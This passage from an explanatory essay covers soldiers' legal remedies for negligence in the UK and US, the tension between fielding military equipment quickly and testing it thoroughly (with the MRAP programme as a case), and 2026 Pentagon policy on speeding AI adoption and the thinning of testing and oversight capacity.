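Lord Mance dissented and would have dismissed every claim as unsuitable for a court. He pointed out that even the tank claims, though framed around equipment, would draw judges into what happened on the battlefield. According to the claimants' own account, an officer had been told where the friendly tanks were but had not passed this on, and about 12 hours later a British crew mistook them for the enemy. *The judicialisation of war?* (Scorer, 2013) reports fierce criticism of the ruling, including one observer's view that it effectively destroyed combat immunity.

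By the majority's reasoning, the immunity would probably not cover a decision at headquarters to buy a gearbox monitor or cancel inspections, but it probably would cover a commander who sent a helicopter the monitor had flagged to collect casualties under fire. Changing the alarm threshold at a desert base falls between the two. Even without immunity, a claimant would have to show that the army failed to take reasonable care, so records of what it tested, and when, would matter a great deal.

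The Snatch claims ended in a settlement, so no trial decided how much care the ministry owed. In 2017 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, apologised to families for delays in bringing better-protected vehicles into service. The Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 left the ruling on combat immunity in place but generally stops courts from extending the time limit beyond six years for claims about overseas operations.

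Prosecutors cannot take the ministry to court for breaking health and safety law. The regulator can instead issue a Crown Censure, which formally records that the evidence would have given a realistic prospect of conviction. It issued one after a military diver died in training, according to IMCA's *Two deaths of military divers* (2020).

### The Feres doctrine in the United States

American soldiers have much less access to the courts. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the government for negligence over injuries "incident to service". Rudolph Feres had died in a barracks fire, far from any battle, and his executor blamed the heating plant, claiming that the army knew or should have known it was defective. The doctrine therefore bars the kind of equipment claim that the British court allowed to proceed.

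Its defenders point out that injured soldiers and bereaved families receive government benefits without having to prove fault, and that lawsuits could undermine discipline by inviting judges to second-guess commanders. Critics reply that the bar reaches far beyond command decisions. *Soldiers’ attempt to sue Army for negligence may end before it begins* (Perez, 2023) reports that it stood in the way of two soldiers who accused the Army of negligence over a sexual abuse scandal. The legal scholar Saira Mohamed goes further, arguing in *Politicians Love to Praise the Troops* that US law treats soldiers as tools.

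Congress has made some exceptions. A law passed in 2019 lets service members file claims with the Pentagon for malpractice at military hospitals. A bipartisan bill modelled on that law would allow claims for sexual assault (Kime, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault*). Neither measure would help the families of a crew that died because a monitor missed a crack.

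The family could sue the manufacturer, but that is difficult too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims about design. A contractor has this defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. It is unclear how the defence would apply to a learned monitor, because no specification describes how the monitor should recognise a crack. The warning condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose the weaknesses they find, but not to look for more.

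### Why delay can be the greater danger

The case for speed starts from *Smith*, where the claims were about protection the soldiers lacked rather than untested equipment. In the illustrative fleet, each month without a good monitor leads to about 0.3 deaths. Nobody can identify the crews a monitor would have saved, but a crash after a missed warning has named victims and probably an inquiry. Officials therefore risk more blame for approving a bad system than for delaying a good one, even when the delay kills more people. Certainty about a system also does not help crews if it comes after the campaign has ended.

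Delay does even more harm because enemies change their methods. After three years of testing, a network detector may excel at catching attacks that intruders no longer use. Its test results lose value over that time, so more testing can leave commanders knowing less about the current threat. Finally, no test range can reproduce every combination of dust, damage, improvised repairs and tired operators, so an army that refuses to field a system until it understands how the system behaves in war may never field it.

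These arguments are weaker for the gearbox monitor than for the network detector, which faces attackers who change their tactics. Field use would also reveal the gearbox monitor's false alarms much sooner than its missed faults.

### The mine-resistant vehicle programme

Mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts from below, are an example of urgent fielding. Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 MRAPs in February 2005, but the Pentagon began buying them in large numbers only after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them its top acquisition priority in May 2007. The previous month, a Marine commander had reported that no marine had died in more than 300 attacks on MRAPs in Anbar province. The Pentagon ordered from several manufacturers at once and continued testing the vehicles while sending them to Iraq.

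After 300 attacks on mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) without a death, the zero-failure formula gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such attacks would be fatal. This holds only if the attacks were independent and future attacks were similar. Insurgents later used larger bombs, which killed troops in MRAPs.

The programme's overall benefit is disputed. Pentagon officials credited the vehicles with saving thousands of lives. *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012), by the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan, found that the vehicles reduced deaths no more than medium-armoured ones that cost about a third as much. Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder defended the programme in the same journal. New dangers also emerged in the field. Some of the tall, heavy vehicles rolled over, and in 2008 three American soldiers drowned when one fell into an Afghan canal. The Pentagon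 later bought a lighter version for Afghanistan's rough terrain.

The MRAP comparison supports fielding a gearbox monitor quickly as an addition to inspection, but gives little support for cancelling inspections. In both cases soldiers face a known danger, and delay leads to deaths. But engineers could explode a bomb under an MRAP and examine the damage, and every attack in Iraq provided another obvious result, whereas a crack that the monitor misses is easy to overlook. The Marines also had 300 attacks to judge by, while the illustrative army has ten faults.

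Davidovic and Regan argue in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that states must test AI-enabled weapons rigorously before deployment, then field them gradually within clearly defined conditions and keep testing them in use. This sequence offers a way to combine speed with care. Their main concern is unjust wars and harm to innocent people, but it would also protect the soldiers who use the equipment. They accept that the aim may have to shift from avoiding all risk to making sure that failures do little harm. They warn that rushed development can frighten rival states into fielding their own systems without enough testing, which weakens the argument that states in an arms race always gain by moving faster.

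### American policy in 2026

The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 favors speed, directing the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. The department is to get the latest commercial models to troops within 30 days of public release. The strategy also calls for constant field experiments, with feedback from operators within days, so its supporters can reasonably say that it moves much of the learning into the field rather than abandoning it.

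The 30-day target does not apply to a gearbox monitor, but the board's power to waive rules might. The rule that testers must withhold an independent data set comes from a department manual, so the board could presumably waive it. Waiving it would save little time and remove one of the best protections against a supplier that tunes its monitor to the known faults.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it now fields so quickly. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance one of its four pillars, but they write that it named no office to carry it out and directed no funding to it. They add that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators will bypass a system whose failures nobody has studied.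 Their argument is mainly about generative AI, which changes far more often than a frozen gearbox monitor.

The audit findings of October 2026 support the worry about capacity. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions as of February. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit on the news site Bot Mutiny, adds that the programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the programme's 64 planned lines of work were incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing needs.

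GAO also reports that the Pentagon moved its AI office under the official for research and engineering in August 2025. The January strategy puts the same official in charge of the Barrier Removal Board. This could help settle disputes quickly, but it also makes one person responsible for both oversight and removing obstacles. The Pentagon's own reasoning suggests that the two aims need not conflict, since it originally justified Responsible AI as a way to build trust and so speed up adoption.

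Program offices may not find clear instructions elsewhere. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI program through the Pentagon's software purchasing rules. They found a workable basis for rapid delivery and AI testing, but weak or missing guidance on training data, when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance. Much of the advice was in supplementary documents, so each office had to interpret it for itself.

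Independent testing has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. GAO later warned that workforce cuts meant weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its weapons test reports. It expects the cuts to save money, while critics fear costly mistakes, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Undocumented shortfalls are especially hard to reconcile with the duty to inform soldiers, because neither the crew nor the official who accepts the risk can take them into account.

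Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires reviewers to treat delays as operational risks, but only for equipment that defends against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It keeps weapon safety reviews but has a task force hold the hazard assessments and approved safety measures for them in one place. Sharing assessments avoids repeated work, provided that reviewers check whether an assessment from one base fits the conditions at another. Under the corrected version of 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

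Recording the harm caused by waiting corrects a bias, since safety reviews usually focus on the danger of going ahead. But if a well-founded refusal counts against a reviewer as much as a careless delay, reviewers may approve systems they should reject. A fair record would estimate both the risk of fielding the system and the risk of waiting.
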